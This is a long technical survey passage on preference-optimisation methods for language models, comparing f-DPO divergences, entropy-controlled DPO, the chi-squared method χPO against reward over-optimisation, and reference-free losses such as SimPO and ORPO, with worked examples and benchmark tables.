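Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with Pythia 2.8B as the base model. They measured accuracy on the preference data, where guessing scores 50 per cent, and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt to measure variety. Besides entropy, the table gives self-BLEU, which is high when a model's answers share many phrases, and distinct-2, the proportion of two-word sequences that are unique. All the samples used for the table were generated at a temperature of 1.

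| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Entropy rises steadily from reverse KL to forward KL, and accuracy mostly falls. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that developers can adjust to suit an application. Compared with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon is 0.4 points less accurate and adds very little variety. Forward KL adds much more variety, but its accuracy is close to chance.

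Wang and colleagues' earlier experiment on IMDb film reviews found the same order of entropies, with reverse KL lowest and forward KL highest. When they put a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty into the reward that PPO maximises, training became unstable, because these penalties fluctuated far more than reverse KL. f-DPO doesn't need to estimate such a reward, and it achieved more reward than PPO for a given divergence.

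A model's accuracy on preference pairs is an imperfect guide to the quality of its writing. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to open-ended questions, the Jensen–Shannon policy beat the reverse KL policy even though it was slightly less accurate on preference pairs. The α-divergence policy did worse than Jensen–Shannon and slightly better than forward KL. The best evidence for f-DPO therefore comes from Jensen–Shannon, whose outputs were hardly more varied than those of reverse KL.

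### Is equal beta a fair comparison?

Wang and colleagues took their training settings for the dialogue experiment from Rafailov and colleagues, whose default beta was 0.1, and reported one policy for each divergence. The same beta can produce very different amounts of training under different divergences. Suppose a pair stops contributing to training once its two implicit rewards differ by 10. Under reverse KL with a beta of 0.1, the policy's margin must move 100 away from the reference model's. Under forward KL with the same beta, the rejected answer only has to become about 100 times less likely, which moves the margin by 4.6. In an answer of 100 tokens, that makes each token about 4.5 per cent less likely on average.

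This could explain much of the table. A forward KL policy may stop after a small move from the reference model, so it would keep most of that model's variety and learn little about which answers people prefer. Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL both need a movement of about 100, and they had almost the same accuracy and entropy.

How the optimal policies in the three-output example compare also depends heavily on whether we match them by beta or by expected reward. At a beta of 0.2, entropy is 0.47 under forward KL and 0.12 under reverse KL, but forward KL also has a lower expected reward, 1.82 against 1.97. Raising beta to 0.33 for reverse KL lowers its expected reward to 1.82 as well. Its optimal policy is then (0.009, 0.158, 0.832), with an entropy of 0.49, slightly above that of forward KL. Forward KL still gives the worst output five times as much probability as reverse KL does, but its policy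 is no longer more varied overall.

A fair experiment would train policies with each divergence at several betas and compare those of equal quality. It would also vary the sampling temperature, which changes variety without retraining. In Wang and colleagues' dialogue experiment, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL policy's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at a temperature of 1 increased it only to 0.210. The higher temperature may well have made the samples worse, but switching to forward KL could have done so too.

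### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, so a model that is 90 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time has an error of 0.2. OpenAI had reported that RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether staying close to the reference model would limit the damage. They prove that it does. For KL, the calibration errors of two policies can differ by at most

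2 × √(2 × KL),

averaged over prompts, and similar bounds hold for other f-divergences with a strictly convex f.

The bound is too loose to be much use in preference training. It reaches 1, the maximum possible calibration error, at a KL of 0.125, far below the KL targets of 3 to 12 that Rafailov and colleagues set for PPO in their film-review experiment.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data with betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in their notation. Calibration error grew during training, but less with larger betas. This is a good reason to use a strong penalty if calibration matters, but it does not favour any particular divergence.

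### Controlling entropy directly

If the aim is to control variety, a developer can adjust entropy itself and keep the rest of reverse KL. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that reverse KL is a difference of two terms:

KL(π || π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's outputs, which is high when the policy writes things the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy term by a weight, here called κ. The loss becomes

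−log σ(β × [κ × (policy's margin) − (reference model's margin)]),

which is the DPO loss when κ = 1. A κ below 1 makes the policy more concentrated, and a κ above 1 makes it more varied.

The optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1/κ) × exp(r(x, y)/(κβ)).

This is the DPO optimum with every probability raised to the power 1/κ and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of κ. In the three-output example, a κ of 0.8 raises C's probability from 0.974 to 0.989, and a κ of 1.2 lowers it to 0.952. H-DPO builds this adjustment into training, whereas ordinary temperature settings only approximate it because they act on one token at a time.

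Omura and colleagues mostly want less entropy, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted more. They argue that reverse KL is sometimes not mode-seeking enough, and illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The best fit under reverse KL can straddle both peaks and put probability in the valley between them. The analogy with language models is weak because a language model can have many peaks. A model flexible enough to match the reference exactly would do so, since that reduces reverse KL to zero.

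Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, three times for each κ. The table shows average scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and instruction-following (IFEval), along with the entropy of the outputs at temperature 1.

| κ | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
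| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

Training with κ set to 0.9 or 0.95 gave better results than DPO on every task, though on GSM8K the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Omura and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which makes the comparison of variety fairer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, policies with a lower κ had more varied outputs at the same accuracy, because they lost less accuracy when the temperature rose.

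The best κ depended on the task. With many attempts at each problem, models trained with a κ below 1 solved more of the mathematics problems. On programming, a κ of 1.1 gave better results once the model had more than 100 attempts. Omura and colleagues suggest that variety helps more in programming because a program can be correct in many ways. They recommend training with ordinary DPO first, then lowering κ if a lower temperature improves the results.

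### Divergences between preferred and rejected outputs

In f-DPO, the f-divergence measures how far the policy is from the reference model, and the penalty keeps it small. Several recent methods also offer a choice of f-divergence but use it for a different purpose. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with many popular losses amounts to estimating the divergence between the set of preferred answers and the set of rejected ones. The better the policy learns to tell the two sets apart, the closer the estimate comes to the true value.

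Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend the idea to rankings of several answers. With only two answers, and r̂_w and r̂_l as their implicit rewards, two of the losses are:

Total variation: ½[σ(r̂_l) − σ(r̂_w)]

Reverse KL: exp(−r̂_w) + r̂_l

In both, r̂ is still DPO's β log(π/π_ref). Whichever divergence the developer picks, the best policy is still the reference model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential, as under a reverse KL penalty. The divergence affects only the score inside the exponential, so total variation can be used here even though it fails the conditions of the f-DPO theorem. "Reverse KL" in these papers likewise refers to a comparison between preferred and rejected answers.

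Reverse KL and total variation worked best for rankings of five answers. The correlation between Qwen2.5-0.5B's ranking and the target ranking was 0.03 before training. It rose to 0.165 with reverse KL and 0.149 with total variation, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 with four other divergences.

In safety training, the best divergence changed with model size. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) scored models on a combination of resistance to harmful requests and general ability. Among the losses that learn from fixed preference data, chi-squared scored highest for a model with 7 billion parameters, at 66 against DPO's 43. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reverse KL scored highest at 57, while chi-squared scored 47 and DPO 30. In the paper's mathematics experiments, which used reinforcement learning, the order changed with both the model and the training data, and the paper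 does not name a best divergence.

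## The case for chi-squared: penalising what the data does not cover

Most work on other divergences aims to control how varied a model's outputs are, but Huang and colleagues changed the divergence because they consider reverse KL too weak to prevent over-optimisation. A learned reward is least reliable for outputs that rarely appear in the data. Reverse KL penalises a policy for producing such outputs, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself.

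The two penalties differ most on outputs that are very rare under the reference model. Suppose a policy gives 1 per cent of its probability to an output that the reference model produces once in a trillion answers. This adds about 0.22 to reverse KL and about 50 million to chi-squared. With a beta of 0.1, a policy trained with reverse KL makes this shift if the learned reward overrates the output by more than about 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes a related argument about heavy-tailed errors, where extreme overestimates are rare but still common enough that a policy can get a very high learned reward while adding little KL and without actually being any better.

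### Measuring coverage

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the preference data. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is then its average density ratio over its own outputs:

C(π) = sum over y of π(y | x) × [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over prompts. The reference model itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability for that answer. If p is 0.001, a dataset of 1,000 answers to the prompt contains about one copy.

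The coefficient equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. It is 2.24 in the first three-output example, where the policy's probabilities were 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. Lowering C's reference probability to 0.0001 raises the coefficient to 1,521.

This number limits how far errors in a learned reward can mislead. Let ε² be the average squared error over the reference model's outputs, and let u be the density ratio. The average error over the policy's outputs equals the average of u × |error| over the reference model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

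√(average of u²) × √(average of error²) = ε√C(π).

Strictly, the errors are in differences between rewards, since those are all that can be learned from comparisons. With an ε of 0.1, the average error is at most 0.15 for the policy with a coefficient of 2.24 and at most 3.9 for the policy with a coefficient of 1,521. The second limit is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 2.

Reverse KL provides no comparable limit. It never exceeds log C(π), so a policy can have a very large coverage coefficient and still have a modest KL.

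### Covering one good policy or all of them

A method that only maximises the learned reward tends to select the policy whose reward is most overestimated. It can therefore guarantee a good result only if the data covers every policy it might select. Researchers call this condition all-policy concentrability. It is hard to meet because the data must include answers that no good policy would give.

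Single-policy concentrability is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the data cover some good policy. The method must then do nearly as well as that policy. The reference model always has a concentrability coefficient of 1, so the method should also never end up much worse than the model it started from.

Methods usually achieve this through pessimism, which means assigning a low value to outputs whose rewards are uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but much greater uncertainty. A pessimistic method picks the more certain action, whereas DPO and ordinary RLHF treat both estimates as exact.

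Earlier pessimistic methods had to calculate the uncertainty explicitly, which is hard for a large language model. The limit ε√C(π) suggests that a penalty that grows with the coverage coefficient, such as the chi-squared divergence, can replace this calculation.

### Deriving χPO

Chi-squared regularisation alone does not work with DPO, because the optimal policy can give an output zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails.

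Huang and colleagues fix this by penalising both divergences:

expected reward − β × chi-squared(π, π_ref) − β × KL(π || π_ref).

The sum is itself an f-divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u. Its derivative is u + log u, which falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so every output keeps some probability and the general f-DPO substitution works. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[u_w + log u_w] − β[u_l + log u_l]),

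where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. The only differences from DPO are the added u terms and a clip, which keeps the expression inside σ between −2R and 2R if true rewards lie between 0 and R.

The KL term is needed only to make the substitution work. Multiplying it by any positive weight up to 1 leaves the theoretical guarantee almost unchanged. A developer who trains a separate reward network can leave out the KL term, and Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for RLHF with a slightly smoothed chi-squared penalty.

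### How far the optimum can move

When the density ratio u is large, u + log u is close to u, so the ratio for a good output rises roughly in proportion to its reward. When u is small, the logarithm dominates, and the probability of a poor output falls exponentially with its reward, as it does under reverse KL.

This puts a firm ceiling on increases. Density ratios average 1 over the reference model's outputs, so at least one output has a ratio of 1 or less, and its u + log u is at most 1. No other output's reward can exceed that one's by more than R, so its u + log u is at most 1 + R/β. The largest density ratio is therefore at most

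1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under reverse KL.

With R = 1 and a beta of 0.1, the limit is 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for reverse KL. With a beta of 0.03, the reverse KL optimum gives almost all the probability to the earlier example of a one-in-a-trillion output with the highest reward, whereas the χPO optimum makes that output only about 31 times as likely as before.

The table uses the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a beta of 0.2. The last column shows how often the optimal policy produces C if C's reference probability is lowered from 0.1 to 0.0001 and A's is raised by the difference.

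| Penalty | A | B | C | C when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| Reverse KL | 0.0002 | 0.026 | 0.974 | 3.5% |
| Forward KL | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.872 | 86% |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.07% |
| Chi-squared + KL (χPO) | 0.014 | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.06% |

χPO is the most cautious about a rare output, but it pays for this when the reward is right. In the main example its expected reward is 1.47, compared with 1.97 for reverse KL. Part of the difference comes only from the choice of beta, since χPO's penalty is stronger at the same value. If we raise beta for reverse KL until both policies have the same expected reward, the reverse KL policy produces the rare C 0.37 per cent of the time, about six times as often as χPO. That is a real advantage, though far smaller than the one at equal beta.

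### When the learned reward is wrong

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the learner cannot tell from the data which of two outputs is good. There is one prompt with four possible outputs, and the learner knows that one of two reward functions is true. Both functions give 0.5 to a safe output and 0 to a common one. Each gives 1 to one of the two rare outputs and 0 to the other, but they disagree about which gets the 1.

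Suppose there are n = 10 preference pairs. Each rare output has a reference probability of 1/(2n), or 0.05, so there is about a 12 per cent chance that neither appears among the 20 answers. If neither does, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies with a beta of 0.1.

| Output | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
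|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| Good but rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Bad and rare | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| Common | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

DPO puts about 94 per cent of its probability on the bad output, and its true expected reward is 0.47 below that of always giving the safe answer. χPO puts 26 per cent on the bad output, and its true expected reward is 0.14 below that of always giving the safe answer. DPO has also made every output in its training data less likely, including the safe one, and moved the probability to an output that is not in that data.

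A larger beta would have helped DPO. At its best beta, about 0.55, DPO loses only 0.16, while χPO loses 0.13 at its own best beta. So with ten pairs, most of the gap comes from comparing the two methods at the same beta. With more data, the choice of method makes a larger relative difference. When n = 1,000 and the rare outputs have a reference probability of 0.0005, DPO loses about 0.030 and χPO about 0.003, each at its best beta.

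Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where the best output is only slightly better than the rest, so that no beta works well for DPO. A small beta still leads to the bad gamble on the original prompt, and a large one stops the policy from learning the small difference on the new prompt. DPO's loss can then shrink no faster than 1/log n at any beta, where n is the number of preference pairs, so halving it requires roughly squaring n. χPO's loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so four times as many pairs are enough to halve it.

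These losses are worst cases because they assume that the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. If it broke the tie at random, DPO would put 94 per cent of its probability on the good rare output as often as on the bad one, and its average reward across the two outcomes would almost equal that of the safe output. The case for χPO therefore depends more on protection from a bad outcome than on a better average reward.

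### The theorem

The main theorem compares the policy that χPO learns with any other policy π*. If we ignore constants and write ε for the statistical error in the learned reward, the shortfall in true expected reward is at most

ε√C(π*) + βC(π*) + ε²/β,

with high probability. Only the coverage of π* appears, so the guarantee needs just one good policy that the data cover well.

The βC(π*) term is the bias. χPO penalises π* for its distance from the reference model even when the learned reward is perfect, so a large beta can make χPO reject a good policy. The ε²/β term is the over-optimisation error, which grows as beta shrinks. To see where this term comes from, let C be the coverage coefficient of the learned policy. The learned reward can overrate this policy by about ε√C, while the penalty subtracts about βC/2. Because the penalty grows faster with C than the overestimate does, the difference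 cannot exceed ε²/(2β). A reverse KL penalty may grow only with log C, in which case it cannot cancel the overestimate.

Suppose π* has a coverage coefficient of 4 and ε is 0.01. With a beta of 0.05, the three terms are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.002, so bias dominates. With a beta of 0.0005, they are 0.02, 0.002 and 0.2, and over-optimisation dominates. The best beta is ε/√C(π*), or 0.005, which makes all three terms 0.02.

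Written out in full, the statistical error is roughly

ε = V × exp(2R) × √(log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and V is the largest gap between two implicit rewards for the same prompt that any candidate allows. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the candidates include the optimum under the mixed penalty.

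### What limits the guarantee

The best beta depends on the coverage of a good policy, which nobody knows in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose beta from data. A beta proportional to 1/√n works without this knowledge, but the main term in the error then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

The exponential factor is more serious. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with exp(4R), so widening the reward range R from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about nine million. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which labellers pick the better of two answers 99.3 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 5, and 99.8 per cent if they differ by 6. Telling these cases apart takes hundreds of comparisons or more. Barla and colleagues' guarantee also has an exponential factor, and they cite a conjecture that no method limited to a fixed dataset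 can avoid it.

The guarantee is also weaker for long answers, because the coverage coefficients of individual tokens multiply. If the coefficient is 1.05 at every token, the coefficient for the whole answer is about 131 at 100 tokens and about 10^21 at 1,000 tokens. The theorem still holds for long answers, but its guarantee is useful only if the good policy stays extremely close to the reference model.

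Some preferences, such as cyclic ones, cannot be explained by any reward. There may then be no best output, so theorists look for a minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data that covers the winner is not enough to find it, because a learner also needs data on the winner's rivals to know that none of them beats it. They construct two cases in which the winner is at most twice as likely as the reference model to produce any given output, yet every method must fail by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

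Their iterative version of χPO, which trains a policy against itself, works under the stronger condition that, for any policy, the data covers a rival that does nearly as well against it as the best rival does. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that offline learning can succeed without explicit pessimism or coverage of every policy if the game itself includes a KL penalty. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns the winner of the game without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues likewise need no coverage condition for chi-squared when the penalty counts towards the score.

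### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler way to seek pessimism is to keep the DPO loss and add a supervised loss that rewards the policy for imitating good answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) illustrates this with three outputs, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO can minimise its loss by giving b zero probability, however it splits the rest between a and c, the worst output. If the loss also rewards a high log π(a), the policy that minimises it always produces a.

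Liu and colleagues base their theory on a pessimistic game. The learner picks the policy that does best against an adversary, who then picks a reward function that fits the data reasonably well but gives that policy a low score. To turn the game into a practical loss, they reverse the order so that the adversary chooses first. The two versions are equivalent if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate.

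Huang and colleagues object that the reward functions a neural network can represent do not form a convex set. In their four-output example, if the average of the two reward functions were also a candidate, the adversary would choose it. The average gives both rare outputs 0.5, so the learner would have no reason to favour either. With only the original two candidates, the learner must commit to one. The supervised loss cannot help it choose, because the two resulting policies differ only in which rare output they favour, and the reference model produces both equally often. DPO with the supervised loss therefore fails in the same way as DPO.

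The supervised loss offers a more general explanation of the failure. When the policy imitates samples from the reference model, this loss equals forward KL plus a constant, so it does little to stop large increases in the probability of rare outputs. Liu and colleagues also allow imitation of the preferred answers, which is a different target but still does not directly constrain outputs missing from the data.

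A supervised loss can still improve results in practice. Liu and colleagues report better scores than DPO on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a small gain with Llama-3-8B. The AlpacaEval win rate corrected for answer length rose from 24.3 to 26.1 per cent, while the uncorrected rate stayed at 21.9 per cent.

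### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. They ran each setting with three random seeds, and GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with reference summaries for 512 posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, with standard errors.

| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
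|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO perform about equally well with a beta of 0.05 and one pass over the data, which Huang and colleagues describe as a standard setup for DPO. χPO does better when training goes on too long or beta is too small. This is useful because developers cannot always tell when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select the best available model.

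The test supports the general idea of a stronger penalty better than it supports chi-squared itself. The density ratio of a whole answer can be large enough to make training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced u + log u with u^α + γ log u, clipped the first term, and tried α = ¼ and 1 with γ = 0.1 and 1. They did not tune DPO similarly. In five of the six settings they seem to have used α = ¼, which turns a ratio of 131 into 3.4. The penalty with α = ¼ is stronger than KL but weaker than chi-squared, and its guarantee improves more slowly with extra data.

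The same beta also does not regularise DPO and χPO equally strongly. With a beta of 0.1, DPO has to move the policy's margin by 100 before two implicit rewards differ by 10. With the unmodified χPO link, the preferred answer only has to become about 96 times as likely, which moves the margin by 4.6. χPO did stay much closer to the reference model in KL during the summarisation runs, but DPO with a larger beta would also have stayed closer, and the experiment did not test that. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen beta, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

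### Later tests and criticism

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty independently of preference data. It assumes only that the learned reward correlates with the true one on the behaviour of a base policy, which serves as the reference model. It proves that maximising the learned reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, as well as in RLHF, chi-squared was often better than KL and less sensitive to the penalty's weight. The policies generated new behaviour throughout training, so these experiments are evidence about the penalty more than about χPO.

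Other researchers have extended the method. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to preference labels that are corrupted or must stay private. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a chi-squared penalty without training, by generating answers from the base model and accepting or rejecting them according to a learned reward.

In the most direct criticism, Barla and colleagues argue that χPO measures coverage against the wrong distribution when a model other than the reference model wrote the data, as is common. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. χPO can therefore treat an answer as uncertain because it is rare under the reference model, even if it appears often in the data.

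An example with three actions demonstrates this. When the data and the reference model both choose the best action 93 per cent of the time, χPO does better than DPO. With the same data, but a reference model that chooses the best action only 0.025 per cent of the time and a beta of 0.001, χPO fails because of its limit on density ratios. The best action's average reward is 0.5 above the others', so even if the learned rewards were perfect, its probability could rise by a factor of at most 1 + 0.5/0.001, or 501, to about 12.5 per cent. DPO also fails in this test, but for the opposite reason: it relies on rewards estimated from too few examples of the two poor actions.

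PEPO, an alternative to χPO, bases its pessimism on disagreement between policies rather than distance from a reference policy. It splits the data into parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and gives an answer a high probability only if all the policies do. It requires no knowledge of where the data came from, but its guarantee covers only problems with a finite table of prompts and answers, while χPO's extends to general classes of model.

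Barla and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won with each method after its best number of passes.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO + supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

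χPO clearly beats the supervised loss on Mistral and roughly ties with it on Llama. It still won most comparisons with the starting model on data that violate its assumptions, so the mismatch weakens the guarantee without making the method useless. PEPO's lead could come from its handling of unfamiliar data or simply from combining several policies, which often helps by itself.

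## The case for removing or changing the reference model

Nearly all the methods above measure distance from the model that training starts from, differing only in how they measure it. Other researchers question the reference model itself. Training is meant to improve on this model, so a penalty for moving away from it may hold the policy back. The reference model also adds computation, because DPO needs its probabilities for every answer in the data. Some methods therefore drop the reference model, while others replace it with a stronger one, update it during training, or ignore it on pairs where it gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one.

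### Training on one margin, generating from another

The main argument for dropping the reference model is that DPO trains the gap between the policy's margin and the reference model's, but the policy generates answers without the reference model. Suppose the reference model's margin on a pair is −20 and training raises the policy's margin to −5. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still about 148 (exp(5)) times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the preferred one.

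Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how common this is. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and counted how often the preferred answer in a validation pair had the higher implicit reward, and how often it had the higher probability. They also tried the simplest reference-free loss, which keeps only the policy's margin:

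−log σ(β × policy's margin).

The last column of the table is the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Loss | Beta | Implicit reward correct (%) | Policy's probabilities correct (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.0 |
| DPO | 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.1 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.3 |
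| DPO | 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.4 |
| Reference-free | 100 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 12.8 |

With a beta of 0.1, a common choice, DPO's implicit reward ranked 72 per cent of pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities did no better than chance. Closing this gap did not produce the best model. The two policies that ranked about 70 per cent of pairs correctly both wrote worse answers than the one that ranked 60.5 per cent correctly. At very small betas, DPO changed the probabilities of a few tokens by extreme amounts. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so answers grew longer. A second model, Tulu 2, broke down altogether at a beta of 0.005.

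It's also unclear whether a misordered pair is a fault. A language model samples one token at a time and never compares two complete answers. A long answer nearly always has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever its quality. Even the regularised optimum can leave a better output less likely than a worse one. In the three-output example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a beta of 10 gives A a weight of 0.50 and B a weight of 0.44, although B has the higher reward.

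### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), deals with the length problem by averaging the log-probability over the tokens of an answer. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin, the amount by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and the rejected one has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.4. In total, the preferred answer is far less likely, with a log-probability of −139 against −92. On average per token it is more likely, at −0.69 against −0.92. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the two scores differ by 0.45, which is short of the target, so training continues to push this pair apart with a gradient weight of 0.76.

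Beta here sets how large a difference in average log-probability counts as enough, since there is no distance from a reference model to penalise. Its values look much larger than DPO's only because the log-probability is averaged over tokens. For a 200-token answer, a beta of 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, and 0.01 is the best beta that Liu and colleagues found for DPO on Mistral.

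ORPO, from a 2024 paper by Hong, Lee and Thorne, combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. Let p(y) be the average probability per token, meaning the exponential of the average log-probability. The odds of an answer are p(y)/(1 − p(y)), and the loss is

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)]).

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and the second trains it to give the preferred answer higher odds than the rejected one. In the example above, the odds are 1 and 0.67, so the supervised term is 0.69 and the preference term is 0.51. With a λ of 0.1, the preference term adds only 0.05 to the loss. ORPO is therefore mostly supervised training, with a small added penalty that discourages rejected answers.

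### Results against DPO

SimPO has usually done better than DPO on chat benchmarks. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained four models with each method on UltraFeedback, choosing beta and the learning rate from two values each. SimPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.3 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's for all four models.

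SimPO's advantage over DPO may not extend to other tasks. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, included both methods as baselines, tuning SimPO on helpful dialogue and leaving DPO at a beta of 0.1. On that task, SimPO's answers beat those of the starting model 86 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for DPO. With the same settings, SimPO fell behind DPO on summarisation (65 against 67 per cent) and far behind on harmless dialogue (68 against 78 per cent).

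Whether ORPO outperforms DPO depends on DPO's beta. A published DPO model with a beta of 0.1 scored 13.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and ORPO scored 14.7 per cent in a comparable setting. Liu and colleagues raised DPO's score to 16.3 per cent by lowering beta to 0.01, which put it ahead of ORPO. However, they took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard and did not tune ORPO, so the result is stronger evidence that DPO had been badly tuned than that ORPO is the worse method.

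### What stops the policy from drifting

In theory, a loss with no reference model has a terrible optimum. Liu and colleagues prove that the simplest reference-free loss corresponds to maximising

expected reward + β × H(π),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Apart from a constant, entropy is the negative of the reverse KL from a uniform distribution. Dropping the reference model is therefore equivalent to using one that gives every possible string of a given length the same probability. Even if 10^300 of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token answers made sense, a beta of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1 would give a sensible answer at most 22,000 times the weight of a nonsensical one, and the optimal policy would write nonsense practically every time.

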